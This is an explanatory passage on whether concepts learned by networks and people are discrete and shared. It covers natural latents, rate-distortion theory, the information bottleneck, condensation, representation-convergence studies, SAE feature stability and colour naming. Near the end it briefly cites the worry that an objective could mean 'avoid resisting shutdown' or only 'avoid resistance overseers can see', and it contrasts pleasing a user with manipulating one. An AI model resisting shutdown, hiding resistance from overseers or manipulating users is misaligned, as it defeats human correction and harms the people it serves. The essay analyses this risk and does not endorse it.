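H(Λ | Xⱼ) is a conditional entropy, measured in bits. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that someone who has seen Xⱼ would still need to ask to learn Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any one region gives the temperature of the whole gas, and once someone knows that temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in a distant region.

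Because real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, Wentworth and Lorell allow an error in each condition. The mediation error, ε_med, is the number of bits of information that the parts still contain about each other once Λ is known. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the largest of the entropies H(Λ | Xⱼ). Some systems have no natural latent even approximately.

### Why two natural latents carry the same information

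Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and agree on how to divide the data into those two parts. Their latents both satisfy mediation but may otherwise be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is also redundant, and therefore natural, it can be determined from Bob's. If the conditions hold only approximately, at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent remain once Bob's is known.

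In the exact case, Bob's latent determines Alice's. Alice's latent is redundant, so she can compute it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone and get the same answer. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, so Alice's two computations are independent too. Two independent quantities can agree every time only if neither varies, just as two dice rolled separately can match every time only if each always lands on the same number. Alice's latent therefore has a single possible value for each value of Bob's. If Bob's latent is natural too, the argument works in reverse, and each latent determines the other.

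Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might remember everything about X₁ or everything about X₂, since either choice makes the two parts independent. To be sure of translating from whichever he picks, Alice needs a latent that can be computed from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This theorem establishes uniqueness, not discreteness. Temperature is a natural latent of the gas even though it can take any value in a range. Two latents also count as the same if they carry the same information, so temperature and its cube are one latent. For the same reason, the theorem can't exclude mixtures like those of a gear's speed and temperature. It narrows the set of concepts by fixing what information the learners share, but it doesn't fix how they divide that information into concepts, or a concept's values or boundaries.

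Two learners' concepts can differ even when knowing one leaves little uncertainty about the other. If their yes-or-no concepts disagree about one case in a thousand, knowing one concept leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other. A bound of 0.02 bits would allow that disagreement and a great many others like it. The theorem also depends on the learners dividing the world into the same parts, and that division is itself a choice of concepts.

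### A coin with a free bias and a coin with two

Estimating a coin's *bias*, its chance of landing heads, illustrates what discrete values would add. Suppose the bias could be any number from 0 to 1. After n flips, the fraction of heads estimates the bias with a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true bias. For p = 0.5 and 100 flips, the typical error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05.

If the learner knows that the bias is either 0.3 or 0.7, it can pick 0.3 if there are fewer than 50 heads, 0.7 if there are more, and guess if there are exactly 50. If the true bias is 0.3, the expected number of heads is 30, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6, so 50 heads is more than four standard deviations away. An exact calculation gives a 0.0016% chance of the wrong answer. With a typical result of 30 heads and 70 tails, the odds in favour of 0.3 are (7/3)⁴⁰ to 1, or about 500 trillion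 to 1.

| Flips | Typical error, any bias allowed | Chance of a wrong choice, 0.3 or 0.7 | Chance of a wrong choice, 0.45 or 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 1.7% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0016% | 16% |
| 400 | 0.025 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ | 2% |

When a coin's bias can be any value, quadrupling the number of flips only halves the typical error in the estimate. When the bias must be one of two well-separated values, such as 0.3 and 0.7, the chance of picking the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of flips. The values 0.45 and 0.55 are just as discrete, but the learner often picks the wrong one after 100 flips because the gap between them is only twice the typical error. The learner also has to know in advance that there are only two candidates. In all three cases, the learner already has the concept of bias and is learning only its value.

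How well a coin's bias meets the redundancy condition for natural latents depends on whether the bias has only a few possible values or can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose the two parts of the system are two batches of 100 flips. If the bias is either 0.3 or 0.7, one batch leaves about 0.00006 bits of uncertainty about it, so the bias is almost perfectly redundant. If the bias can be any number in the range, one batch leaves infinite uncertainty, because no finite number of flips can fix every decimal place. The bias then meets the condition, even approximately, only if the learner rounds it. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* accordingly counts a die's bias as this kind of latent only "to reasonable precision".

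Rounding makes the values discrete but doesn't settle where the boundaries between them go. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two answers nearly always agree, and seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the other. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

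But if Carol asked whether more than 51% of the flips were heads, the uncertainty would be almost the same, because it comes from coins whose bias is close to the threshold, and those are about as common near 51% as near 50%. The mathematics doesn't favour either threshold. That would also be true if every coin's bias had to be 0.3 or 0.7, but then the choice wouldn't matter, because both thresholds would separate the two kinds of coin.

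### Replacing an uncertain summary with a definite one

Wentworth and Lorell also use a weaker definition, which requires only that someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about Λ from the other. Neither part has to fix Λ, so the latent can stay uncertain. They call such latents *stochastic* and the stricter kind *deterministic*. If every good stochastic latent had a nearby deterministic one, learners could replace a vague summary with a definite one with little loss.

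They announced a proof of this in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw that nobody could repair. Lorell (2026) reports a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He produced it with the help of language models and checked it by computer in the proof language Lean. The proof shows that, for two observations with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times that of any stochastic latent, where C is the same for every system. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771. Others soon reduced it to 96, and a commenter reported a proof that it can't be below about 1.95.

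A constant of 96 is too large to give a useful guarantee for the coin. For two batches of 1,000 flips, the unrounded bias has a total error of about 1 bit as a stochastic latent, because each batch reveals half a bit about the bias that the other doesn't. Longer batches don't reduce this error. The theorem therefore guarantees a definite summary with an error of at most 96 bits. But the batches share only about 3.9 bits of information, so a learner who ignored the coin entirely would have a far smaller error than that. A constant near 2, which Lorell expects from numerical tests, would make the guarantee meaningful here.

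A comment on Lorell's post gives an example, worked out by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, of how definite summaries (latents) differ from uncertain ones. Let X be the result of a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. An uncertain summary can reveal X with probability λ and otherwise reveal nothing. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the summary changes smoothly from no concept of X to a complete one, and at λ = 0.01 its redundancy error is only 0.005 bits. A definite summary has to sort the four combinations of X and Y into groups. There are only 15 ways to do this, and all have a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits except the one that puts all four combinations in a single group, which reveals nothing.

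Definite concepts over finitely many observations are always discrete because there are only finitely many ways to sort the observations. Under the theorem, a latent's values are definite, but its boundaries can still be close to the alternatives.

### When the best code uses separate values

Claude Shannon founded rate-distortion theory, the study of how little information can describe a source to a given accuracy. Suppose a code replaces each number X from the source with a number Y. For squared error, the least information needed is

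R(D) = min I(X; Y), over all codes whose average value of (X − Y)² is at most D.

Here I(X; Y) is the number of bits of information Y provides about X. A mind with limited memory faces a similar problem, so the form of the best code suggests what its concepts might look like.

Kenneth Rose proved in 1994 that the best code often uses only separate values, even when the source is continuous. The exception is a source that equals some other variable plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of variance D, where D is the allowed mean squared error. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 cannot be such a sum, because Gaussian noise has no upper or lower limit. The best code for that number therefore uses finitely many values whenever some error is allowed.

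A learner with no information about this number should always guess 0.5, for an average squared error of 0.083. To reduce the error to 0.065 with as little information as possible, it should guess one of two values, 0.365 or 0.635. To reduce it to 0.054, it should still use two values, but move them to 0.328 and 0.672. As the target error gets lower, the learner should eventually use a third value, then a fourth. Two learners with slightly different error targets will usually have the same number of values in slightly different places.

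A Gaussian source, by contrast, has a continuous best code at every accuracy. If its variance is 1 and the permitted squared error is 0.25, the best code needs ½ log₂(1/0.25) = 1 bit, and its values follow a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 0.75. Rose noted that the Gaussian is the only source with this property.

Many natural categories probably lie between these cases. Suppose two species of bird weigh 10 and 20 grams on average, and weights within each species are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gram. If a squared error of 1 is acceptable, a learner should use exactly two values, 10 and 20. These discrete values come from the world, much as Wentworth expects. But if the squared error must be 0.25, the best code is continuous, with a Gaussian spread of variance 0.75 around each value.

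Rose's theorem is about a concept's values, and it depends on limited information, so a network with spare capacity is under less pressure to use few values. The theorem also concerns the best possible code, which can be only negligibly better than a continuous one. For example, cutting off a Gaussian's tails ten standard deviations from the mean would make the best code discrete, but training would gain almost nothing from finding it.

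### How categories split

In rate-distortion theory, someone has to choose the measure of error. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek removed that choice in 1999 with the *information bottleneck*, in which a summary is good if it helps to predict something else. A learner observes X, wants to predict Y, and keeps only a summary T. The best summary minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y).

The learner's score falls by 1 for each bit that T retains about X and rises by β for each bit that T reveals about Y. A larger β makes it worth retaining more bits about X.

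Suppose half the mushrooms in a wood are red and half are brown, and 90% of the red ones and 10% of the brown ones are poisonous. The learner sees a mushroom's colour and wants to predict whether it is poisonous. The best summary sorts mushrooms into categories, sometimes at random when β is low.

| β | Number of categories | Share of poisonous mushrooms in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.57 | 2 | 42% and 58% |
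| 1.6 | 2 | 33% and 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 14% and 86% |
| 5 | 2 | 10% and 90% |

The learner does best by ignoring colour and using a single category when β is below 1.5625. Above that threshold, the category splits in two. The threshold is 1/0.8², where 0.8 is the correlation between colour and poison. With more kinds of object, categories keep splitting as β grows. For example, "animal" might divide into "bird" and "mammal" before "bird" divides again.

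The number of categories jumps at a threshold, but their content changes smoothly. The two categories are identical when they split and then move apart quickly, so just above the threshold they can be closer together than any given training error. A learner at β = 1.6 has slightly different categories from one at β = 1.61. The set of categories is therefore discrete at any one capacity, but the boundaries between them shift continuously as capacity changes.

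Gaussian data are again an exception, because the values in the summary vary continuously. Gal Chechik and colleagues showed in 2005 that when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the best summary consists of weighted sums of the inputs with added noise. The learner still starts to track new sums at definite thresholds as β grows.

### Many concepts at once

A mind needs many overlapping concepts, but a single natural latent has no internal parts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, is about dividing a description of the world into many latents, each labeled with the observations it helps explain. A description is perfect if, for every group of observations, the information in all the latents that help explain at least one of them adds up to the information in the group itself, because then describing a group never requires irrelevant information.

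*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates this with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of the same shape, and the clusters form two pairs. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones is perfect for the 36 points as a whole but does badly on most smaller groups. Another model has one latent for each cluster's centre, one for each pair's centre and one for the shared shape. It does well on most smaller groups, but it isn't perfect, because a few points don't reveal a cluster's centre exactly.

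Eisenstat proved that when two descriptions of the same observations are both perfect, a concept and all the more general concepts above it in one description together determine the matching collection in the other. One such collection is a cluster's centre, its pair's centre and the shared shape. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about two natural latents is a special case, with only one latent to match. When the descriptions are imperfect, information can leak into neighbouring concepts, and a learner may need a slightly larger collection from one description to recover a concept in the other.

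Condensation comes closer than natural latents to the claim that concepts are discrete. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat calls latents well separated if the lists of observations they explain differ by more than a set number of entries. Two almost perfect descriptions with well-separated latents should then match one to one. Without separation, a few latents in one description determine each latent in the other. He explains these consequences informally and leaves the precise theorems for later. Separation depends on which observations the latents explain, not on what they mean, so two notions of theft that explain all the same cases in slightly different ways would not count as separate latents.

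Eisenstat's example of a random walk shows how two learners' concepts can match only approximately. A walker takes 1,000 steps, each to the left or right at random. One learner divides the walk at step 500 and remembers the walker's position there, then divides each half in the same way, and so on. Another learner makes its first division at step 510. Both descriptions work because, given the position at any step, the earlier and later parts of the walk are independent. The two remembered positions typically differ by about 3, compared with a spread of about 22 in the position at step 500. Each learner can estimate the other's variables from a few of its own, but their concepts aren't the same, and any nearby step could serve as the dividing point.

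He leaves open what happens in a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, where regions of aligned atoms contain smaller regions of every size. Ordinary scenes may raise the same difficulty. A tree is much larger than a twig, so a learner can recover the tree's rough outline without seeing the twig. A large branch is harder to separate from the tree, because the outline depends partly on the branch. These points concern the set of concepts, which seems likely to be discrete when the world has clearly separate scales and may not be otherwise.

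### What training leaves behind

Unlike these theorems, *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) describes gradient descent, and it solves the course of training exactly for a simple network. The data have two concepts, shape and colour, which give four classes: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. In the network's internal space, one arrow runs from the average red circle to the average red square, and another from the average blue circle to the average blue square. *Abstraction*, α, is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. If α = 1, the network represents shape in the same way whatever the colour.

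Let ν be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour, as a fraction of the strength of shape alone. It has one value for the inputs, ν_x, and another for the targets that the network learns to predict, ν_y. If training continues forever, abstraction ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, α is about 0.82, and the arrows are 35 degrees apart. Reducing ν_y to 0.01 raises α only to about 0.90, which narrows the angle to about 25 degrees. Longer training wouldn't remove the remaining angle, since the formula is already for unlimited training time.

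If the targets contain no interaction, ν_y is 0 and α reaches exactly 1 whatever the inputs are. Clean labels, such as separate yes-or-no answers for shape and colour, meet this condition. A wide range of starting conditions then leads to one exact result, as the reply from concepts requires. But this depends on the targets themselves meeting an exact condition, and human judgements of harm or fairness are unlikely to be free of all interaction with context.

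The simple model leaves out much of what happens in practice. When Yang and colleagues trained a deep image network on pictures of coloured shapes, its abstraction rose and fell before levelling off well below 1. Greater depth improves abstraction, but they prove that two common nonlinearities, the operations that let a network compute more than weighted sums, weaken it. They find evidence of this weakening in two large open models, DINOv3 and Gemma 4.

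Imperfect abstraction moves a concept's boundary. Suppose someone builds a shape detector from red examples alone and then applies it to blue objects. If it would misclassify 2.3% of them under perfect abstraction, it would misclassify about 5% at α = 0.82, according to the researchers' approximation. The network has the right concepts, shape and colour, but "square" covers slightly different cases in each colour. The angle also varies smoothly with ν_x and ν_y, so two networks trained on slightly different data end up with slightly different boundaries.

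*How to Tame Your LLM* (2025) makes a much stronger claim about large language models. Under the assumptions of its main theorem, a model's continuous internal space divides into a finite number of basins, regions where its state tends to stay, and each basin corresponds to a stable category of meaning. There are around ten basins, far fewer than the concepts in ordinary speech. The paper also describes the space as convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. The categories would then be discrete, but with no gaps between the basins, so a state near the edge of one could be arbitrarily close to another.

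*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines whether small differences in what two systems have learned lead to small differences in their internal structure. Cifuentes models a system's knowledge of the world as a *transducer*, a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and predicts what the system will observe. Two transducers can make identical predictions with different states. For example, one can produce the sequence 010101… with two states and another with four, two of which are redundant.

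Cifuentes proves that, for ordinary transducers, some patterns of prediction have several implementations with no good approximate translation between them, so agreement about predictions doesn't ensure agreement about concepts. Agreement about predictions ensures more for *linear* transducers, whose states are points in a space and change by matrix multiplication. For any pattern that needs finitely many dimensions, the smallest linear transducers whose predictions are within a sufficiently small ε of that pattern all translate approximately into the pattern's own smallest transducer. The error is at most Γε, where Γ is a constant that depends on the pattern. A similar result holds, under mild conditions, for *predictive* transducers, in which the last state, action and observation together fix the next state.

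Researchers have found structure like that of predictive transducers inside trained networks, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has looked for the linear kind. If networks contain either kind, his result is reassuring about the set of concepts, because systems with nearly the same predictions would have nearly the same internal states. But it doesn't guarantee the exactness that a knife-edge target needs. If Γ is 20 and the predictions are off by 0.001, the bound allows a structural error of 0.02.

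## Whether different networks and different people share the same concepts

The theorems about shared concepts describe ideal or simplified learners, but researchers can also compare real ones. If concepts are discrete, two learners' concepts should either match or clearly differ, with few near misses.

### Comparing networks by their neighbours

Much of the recent work on networks starts from the proposal in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Photographs and captions are like two sets of shadows of the same objects, so a network trained on either might come to represent those objects in the same way.

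Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. These would narrow the range of representations that networks learn, but that range could still be continuous.

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The axes of one network's space don't correspond to those of another's, so researchers compare how the points relate to each other. Huh and colleagues give two networks the same n items and find the k nearest neighbours of each item in each network. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

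score = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in network A. Suppose two networks place six animals along a line, and k is 2.

| Animal | Position in A | Position in B | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0 | 0 | finch, penguin | finch, penguin | 2 |
| Finch | 1 | 1 | robin, penguin | robin, penguin | 2 |
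| Penguin | 4 | 8 | finch, robin | seal, whale | 0 |
| Seal | 9 | 9 | whale, salmon | penguin, whale | 1 |
| Whale | 11 | 11 | seal, salmon | seal, salmon | 2 |
| Salmon | 13 | 13 | whale, seal | whale, seal | 2 |

The networks share 9 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.75. Neighbours picked at random would give 0.4 on average, because each animal has only five possible neighbours. With 1,024 items and k = 10, that average would be about 0.01.

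Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found that models that did well on more visual tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models were more aligned with vision models, but the highest alignment score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

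### Larger and stricter tests

Some similarity scores rise for reasons that have nothing to do with concepts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares two networks' tables of similarities between items. Two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 1,024 items and 1,024 dimensions, would have a CKA of about 0.5, and more dimensions would raise it. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper networks because they have more layers to try.

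Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then counted only the part of the real score above what shuffled captions could plausibly produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. The networks placed the same items close together, but at different distances.

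Junwon You, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the agreement was limited to close neighbours in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two networks had in common. In the example with six animals, both networks link robin to finch, finch to penguin, penguin to seal, and so on, so they agree perfectly on this measure, even though the distance from finch to penguin is 3 in one and 7 in the other.

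In the same 204 pairs, agreement about links rose with model size much as agreement about neighbours did. Junwon You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the networks. When a 10% mismatch in length cut the credit to about 0.4, the scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for links. When a 1% mismatch had that effect, both fell to about 6%. Stricter scoring was bound to lower the scores, but it also flattened the rise in agreement with model size, which is harder to attribute to the scoring alone. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders measures of alignment by strength, since two networks can meet a weak criterion and fail a stronger one.

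The reply from concepts depends on how far the intended concept is from its rivals. Two networks might have the same closest rival to the intended concept, but that rival might be much closer in one network than in the other. The same training error could then be harmless in one network and cause a wrong choice in the other.

A test with 1,024 items also provides little evidence about fine distinctions. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that if a small collection contains only two cars, both networks will match them because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the models' agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135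 to 0.008, and their agreement on the single nearest fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

A bigger collection makes the test harder for any pair of networks, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The collapse was therefore specific to comparisons between pictures and text. Agreement between pictures and text held steady when k grew with the collection, so that each item's neighbours were always the nearest 1% of items. The two kinds of network seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

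Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, to look for the source of the difference. They ranked all pairs of images by similarity in each network and correlated the rankings. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Longer captions raised agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing information doesn't explain the whole gap. For images within a single class, agreement between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, so detail doesn't explain the whole gap either.

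They also found that recent language models no longer become more aligned with vision as they improve on tests of reasoning and knowledge. But six language models that read the same captions ranked images within a class almost the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Comparing language models with each other is more relevant to a developer who trains them, although the models may agree partly because they learned from much of the same text.

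### Whether networks share individual features

Neighbour scores can't identify single concepts, because they stay the same when a network's space is rotated. Suppose one network represents a gear's speed, ω, and its temperature, T, on separate axes with comparable scales. A second network has the axes (ω + T)/√2 and (ω − T)/√2. Every distance between two gears is the same in both networks, so they get a perfect score on any of these measures, but they share no axis. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument for convergence has the same limit. They show that, in an idealised world, certain networks trained on different recordings of the same events would learn the same similarities between events, but rotating the axes would leave those similarities unchanged.

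Researchers often look for single concepts in a network by training a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). The SAE rewrites the first network's activations, its internal numbers for a given input, as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the first network's activation space and ideally responds to one thing, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency.

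If a network's features form a definite list, two SAEs trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting values. They paired up the features and called a pair shared if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For larger SAEs trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one still appeared in none of the others.

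The distribution of similarities favours discreteness more than these percentages do. It had two peaks, one for features with a close counterpart and one for features with no real counterpart, as we would expect if concepts were discrete. The evidence is weak, however, because both SAEs described the same network. The network's concepts did not change between the two runs, so the mismatches reflect the SAE method and not a difference between two learners. The threshold for a match was also loose, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two features. An angle that small is very unlikely to arise by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but it is far too large to show that the features are identical.

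In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model. Using the same matching standard, they found that 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the network's activations, while the unstable ones tended to respond to rare surface patterns such as fragments of words. The stable share fell sharply in a GPT-2 with random parameters, so the stable features come from something the network learned.

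The unstable features from different runs filled much the same low-dimensional region of the network's space, so they weren't simply noise, but each SAE divided the region along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but a given feature inside it reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so in such a region the data may give no reason to prefer one set of concepts over slightly rotated alternatives.

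The share of features that look stable depends on the type of SAE. In an older type, which penalises the total activity of its features, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. With more training, the unstable share in the main type fell to about 8% and then levelled off.

Comparing networks requires translating between their activation spaces. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single SAE dictionary for four language models, with learned adapters that map each model's activations into a common space. The dictionary uses 32 features at a time. When two models processed the same text, they shared about 24 of their 32 active features (59–61% of the features active in either model). A fifth model, which was not used to train the dictionary, did equally well. This is good evidence that language models represent many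 of the same things, although the adapters may have created some of the agreement.

### The same neighbours with different boundaries

Two networks can give every item the same neighbours and still differ in what falls under a concept. Suppose both place the six animals as network A does, with the penguin at 4, but one classifies everything below 3 as a bird and the other everything below 6. Their alignment score is 1, but only the second classifies the penguin as a bird. A small movement can also change the classification. If both networks have the boundary at 4.1 and the penguin moves from 4 to 4.2 in one of them, no animal's neighbours change, but that network no longer classifies the penguin as a bird.

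Averages also hide rare disagreements. If two concepts differ on one input in 10,000, a random test of 1,024 items has about a 10% chance of including even one disputed case. A system that makes a million decisions would face about a hundred such cases. Unusual inputs, or a system that searches for disputed cases, could produce many more.

An SAE feature's boundary can leave out cases that belong to the concept. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work on dictionaries that contain both a general feature, such as "starts with the letter L", and a specific one for the word "lion". The general feature may then fail to respond to "lion", although it responds to other words that start with L. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists this among several known ways dictionaries vary with the training set-up. Someone comparing two dictionaries could reasonably conclude that both contain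 "starts with the letter L", even though the two features cover different words.

Training the same kind of network more than once can produce different results. Chan and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which separate training runs of BERT, an early language model, generalised differently to new tasks. They also cite a 2023 study in which small networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a mathematical task.

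*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies an older philosophical puzzle, the disjunction problem, to these comparisons. Suppose a network enters the same internal state when shown a mushroom or a mushroom-shaped toy. The state might represent mushrooms and misrepresent the toy as one, or it might correctly represent "mushroom or mushroom-shaped toy". Measures based on how representations vary together can't distinguish these two cases. If two networks both confuse toys with mushrooms, the shared error raises their similarity score.

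Convergence is therefore better evidence that networks share concepts than that those concepts cover exactly the same cases. If networks with different designs and data all place birds close together, an objective can probably refer to some concept of a bird. The scores are much weaker evidence of where that concept stops. They are weakest for the choices that worry Thornley, such as the one between "avoid resisting shutdown" and "avoid resistance that overseers can see". These apply to nearly the same situations, so telling them apart requires the kind of fine distinction on which networks agree least.

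### Ten to thirty concepts of a penguin

Wentworth's original claim was about people, and he supported it by pointing to how quickly they learn each other's words. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Louis Marti, Shengyi Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether people mean the same thing by a common noun. Participants answered questions about familiar animals and well-known American politicians. Some questions were about similarity, such as whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, and others were about features, such as whether a penguin is heavy.

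Marti and colleagues used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers and estimates the number of groups from the data. Because a sample will miss rare groups, they also used a technique that ecologists developed to estimate how many species live in an area from the ones they catch. If many variants of a concept appear only once in the sample, the sample probably missed others.

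By one study's estimate, even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 measurably different variants of meaning in the population. If 10 variants were equally common, two people picked at random would share one 10% of the time. With 30, they would share one about 3% of the time. These figures would be higher if some variants were more common than others. For example, if 30% of people held one of 10 variants and the other nine were equally common, two people would share a variant about 14% of the time. Participants were mostly unaware of the variation and overestimated how many others shared their view.

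The study is strong evidence against the idea that everyone who uses a word has the same concept in every respect. Wentworth doesn't need that idea, because he rules out only concepts that are different yet arbitrarily close. Counting variants can't settle whether such concepts exist, because the grouping method assumes that people fall into groups. If concepts of a penguin varied smoothly across the population, the method would still divide people into groups, and more data would usually produce finer groups.

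Another limit is that much of the measured variation is in what people believe about a thing or which of its features they notice, and this can vary without changing which things the concept applies to. Two people may disagree about whether Abraham Lincoln was more like Ronald Reagan or Barack Obama but still use his name for the same man. People who disagree about whether penguins are heavy can likewise pick out the same animals at a zoo.

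That is somewhat reassuring for a developer who only needs a system to identify penguins, but less so if the objective depends on how concepts compare. A system told to treat each new case like the most similar old one would behave differently under each variant of the concept, even if every variant covered the same animals.

### Where green becomes blue

Colour is a harder test for the discreteness claim because hues shade into each other, yet languages divide them into a small number of named categories. In *Efficient compression in human color naming and its evolution* (2018), Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp and colleagues studied how languages do this. They used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named 330 colour chips, and added similar data for English.

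Zaslavsky and colleagues model naming as communication. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and the listener uses the word to reconstruct the colour. More categories let the listener reconstruct the colour more accurately but require the speaker to convey more information. They used the information bottleneck to calculate the best possible trade-off between accuracy and the amount of information conveyed, and found that the languages came close to it. Languages with few colour words and languages with many were both efficient, at different points along the trade-off.

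The best category systems in the model have soft edges, and so do those in real languages. Nearly everyone uses the same name for a color chip in the middle of a category, but speakers disagree about chips near its border. As accuracy becomes more important, categories in the model split and move apart, as the mushroom categories did. Languages can therefore differ in two ways. One may have a category that another lacks, as Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, or the two may have similar categories with slightly different borders.

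The second kind of difference is a near miss of the sort that Wentworth rules out, and it can occur between speakers of the same language. Each row of the survey's chart has 40 chips, one per hue. Suppose each speaker has a sharp border between green and blue, and its position varies across speakers with a standard deviation of one chip. Two speakers' borders would then be about 1.1 chips apart on average, so they would typically disagree about one chip in the row. Their concepts of blue would be slightly different, and they would rarely notice.

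Wentworth might answer that the natural concept is a typical blue, or the community's pattern of usage, and that differences in where individuals draw the border are noise. The best examples of colour words do vary less than the borders. But a person or AI system deciding whether a borderline chip is blue needs a rule, and a typical example doesn't supply one. If the concept is instead the community's pattern of usage, no single speaker has to hold it exactly.

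He could also object that colour is not a typical concept. No animal is halfway between a penguin and a chicken, so two people can draw the border in slightly different places and still agree about every real case. This is a fair point, and it suggests that discreteness depends on whether the world has a gap where people draw the line. Many concepts that matter for safety seem closer to colours. For example, pleasing a user and manipulating one are clearly different at the extremes, but flattery, selective emphasis and well-timed favours fall between them.

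A 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between colour words inside language models, which learn mostly from text, resemble the distances people perceive between colours. Huh and colleagues reproduced this and obtained roughly the same layout from the colours that occur near each other in photographs. This is evidence that networks and people share a continuous space of colours, but not that they divide it in the same places.

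In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias toward efficient compression*, Nathaniel Imel and Noga Zaslavsky (2025) studied how language models divide colours into categories. They asked two models, since superseded, to name colours in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to native speakers, while Llama 3.3 70B used a simpler system that was still efficient. They then gave the models random systems of invented colour words and used each round of answers as examples for the next. Over many rounds, these systems became more efficient and more like those of human languages, as they do when people perform a similar task.

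The experiment suggests that the models tend away from arbitrary divisions, though they may have drawn on the colour categories they already knew. Many systems are close to the best trade-off, and moving one border by a single chip changes a system's efficiency very little, so the tendency towards efficiency doesn't determine a single system. Gemini and Llama ended up with different systems in English even though both were trained on a vast amount of human text.

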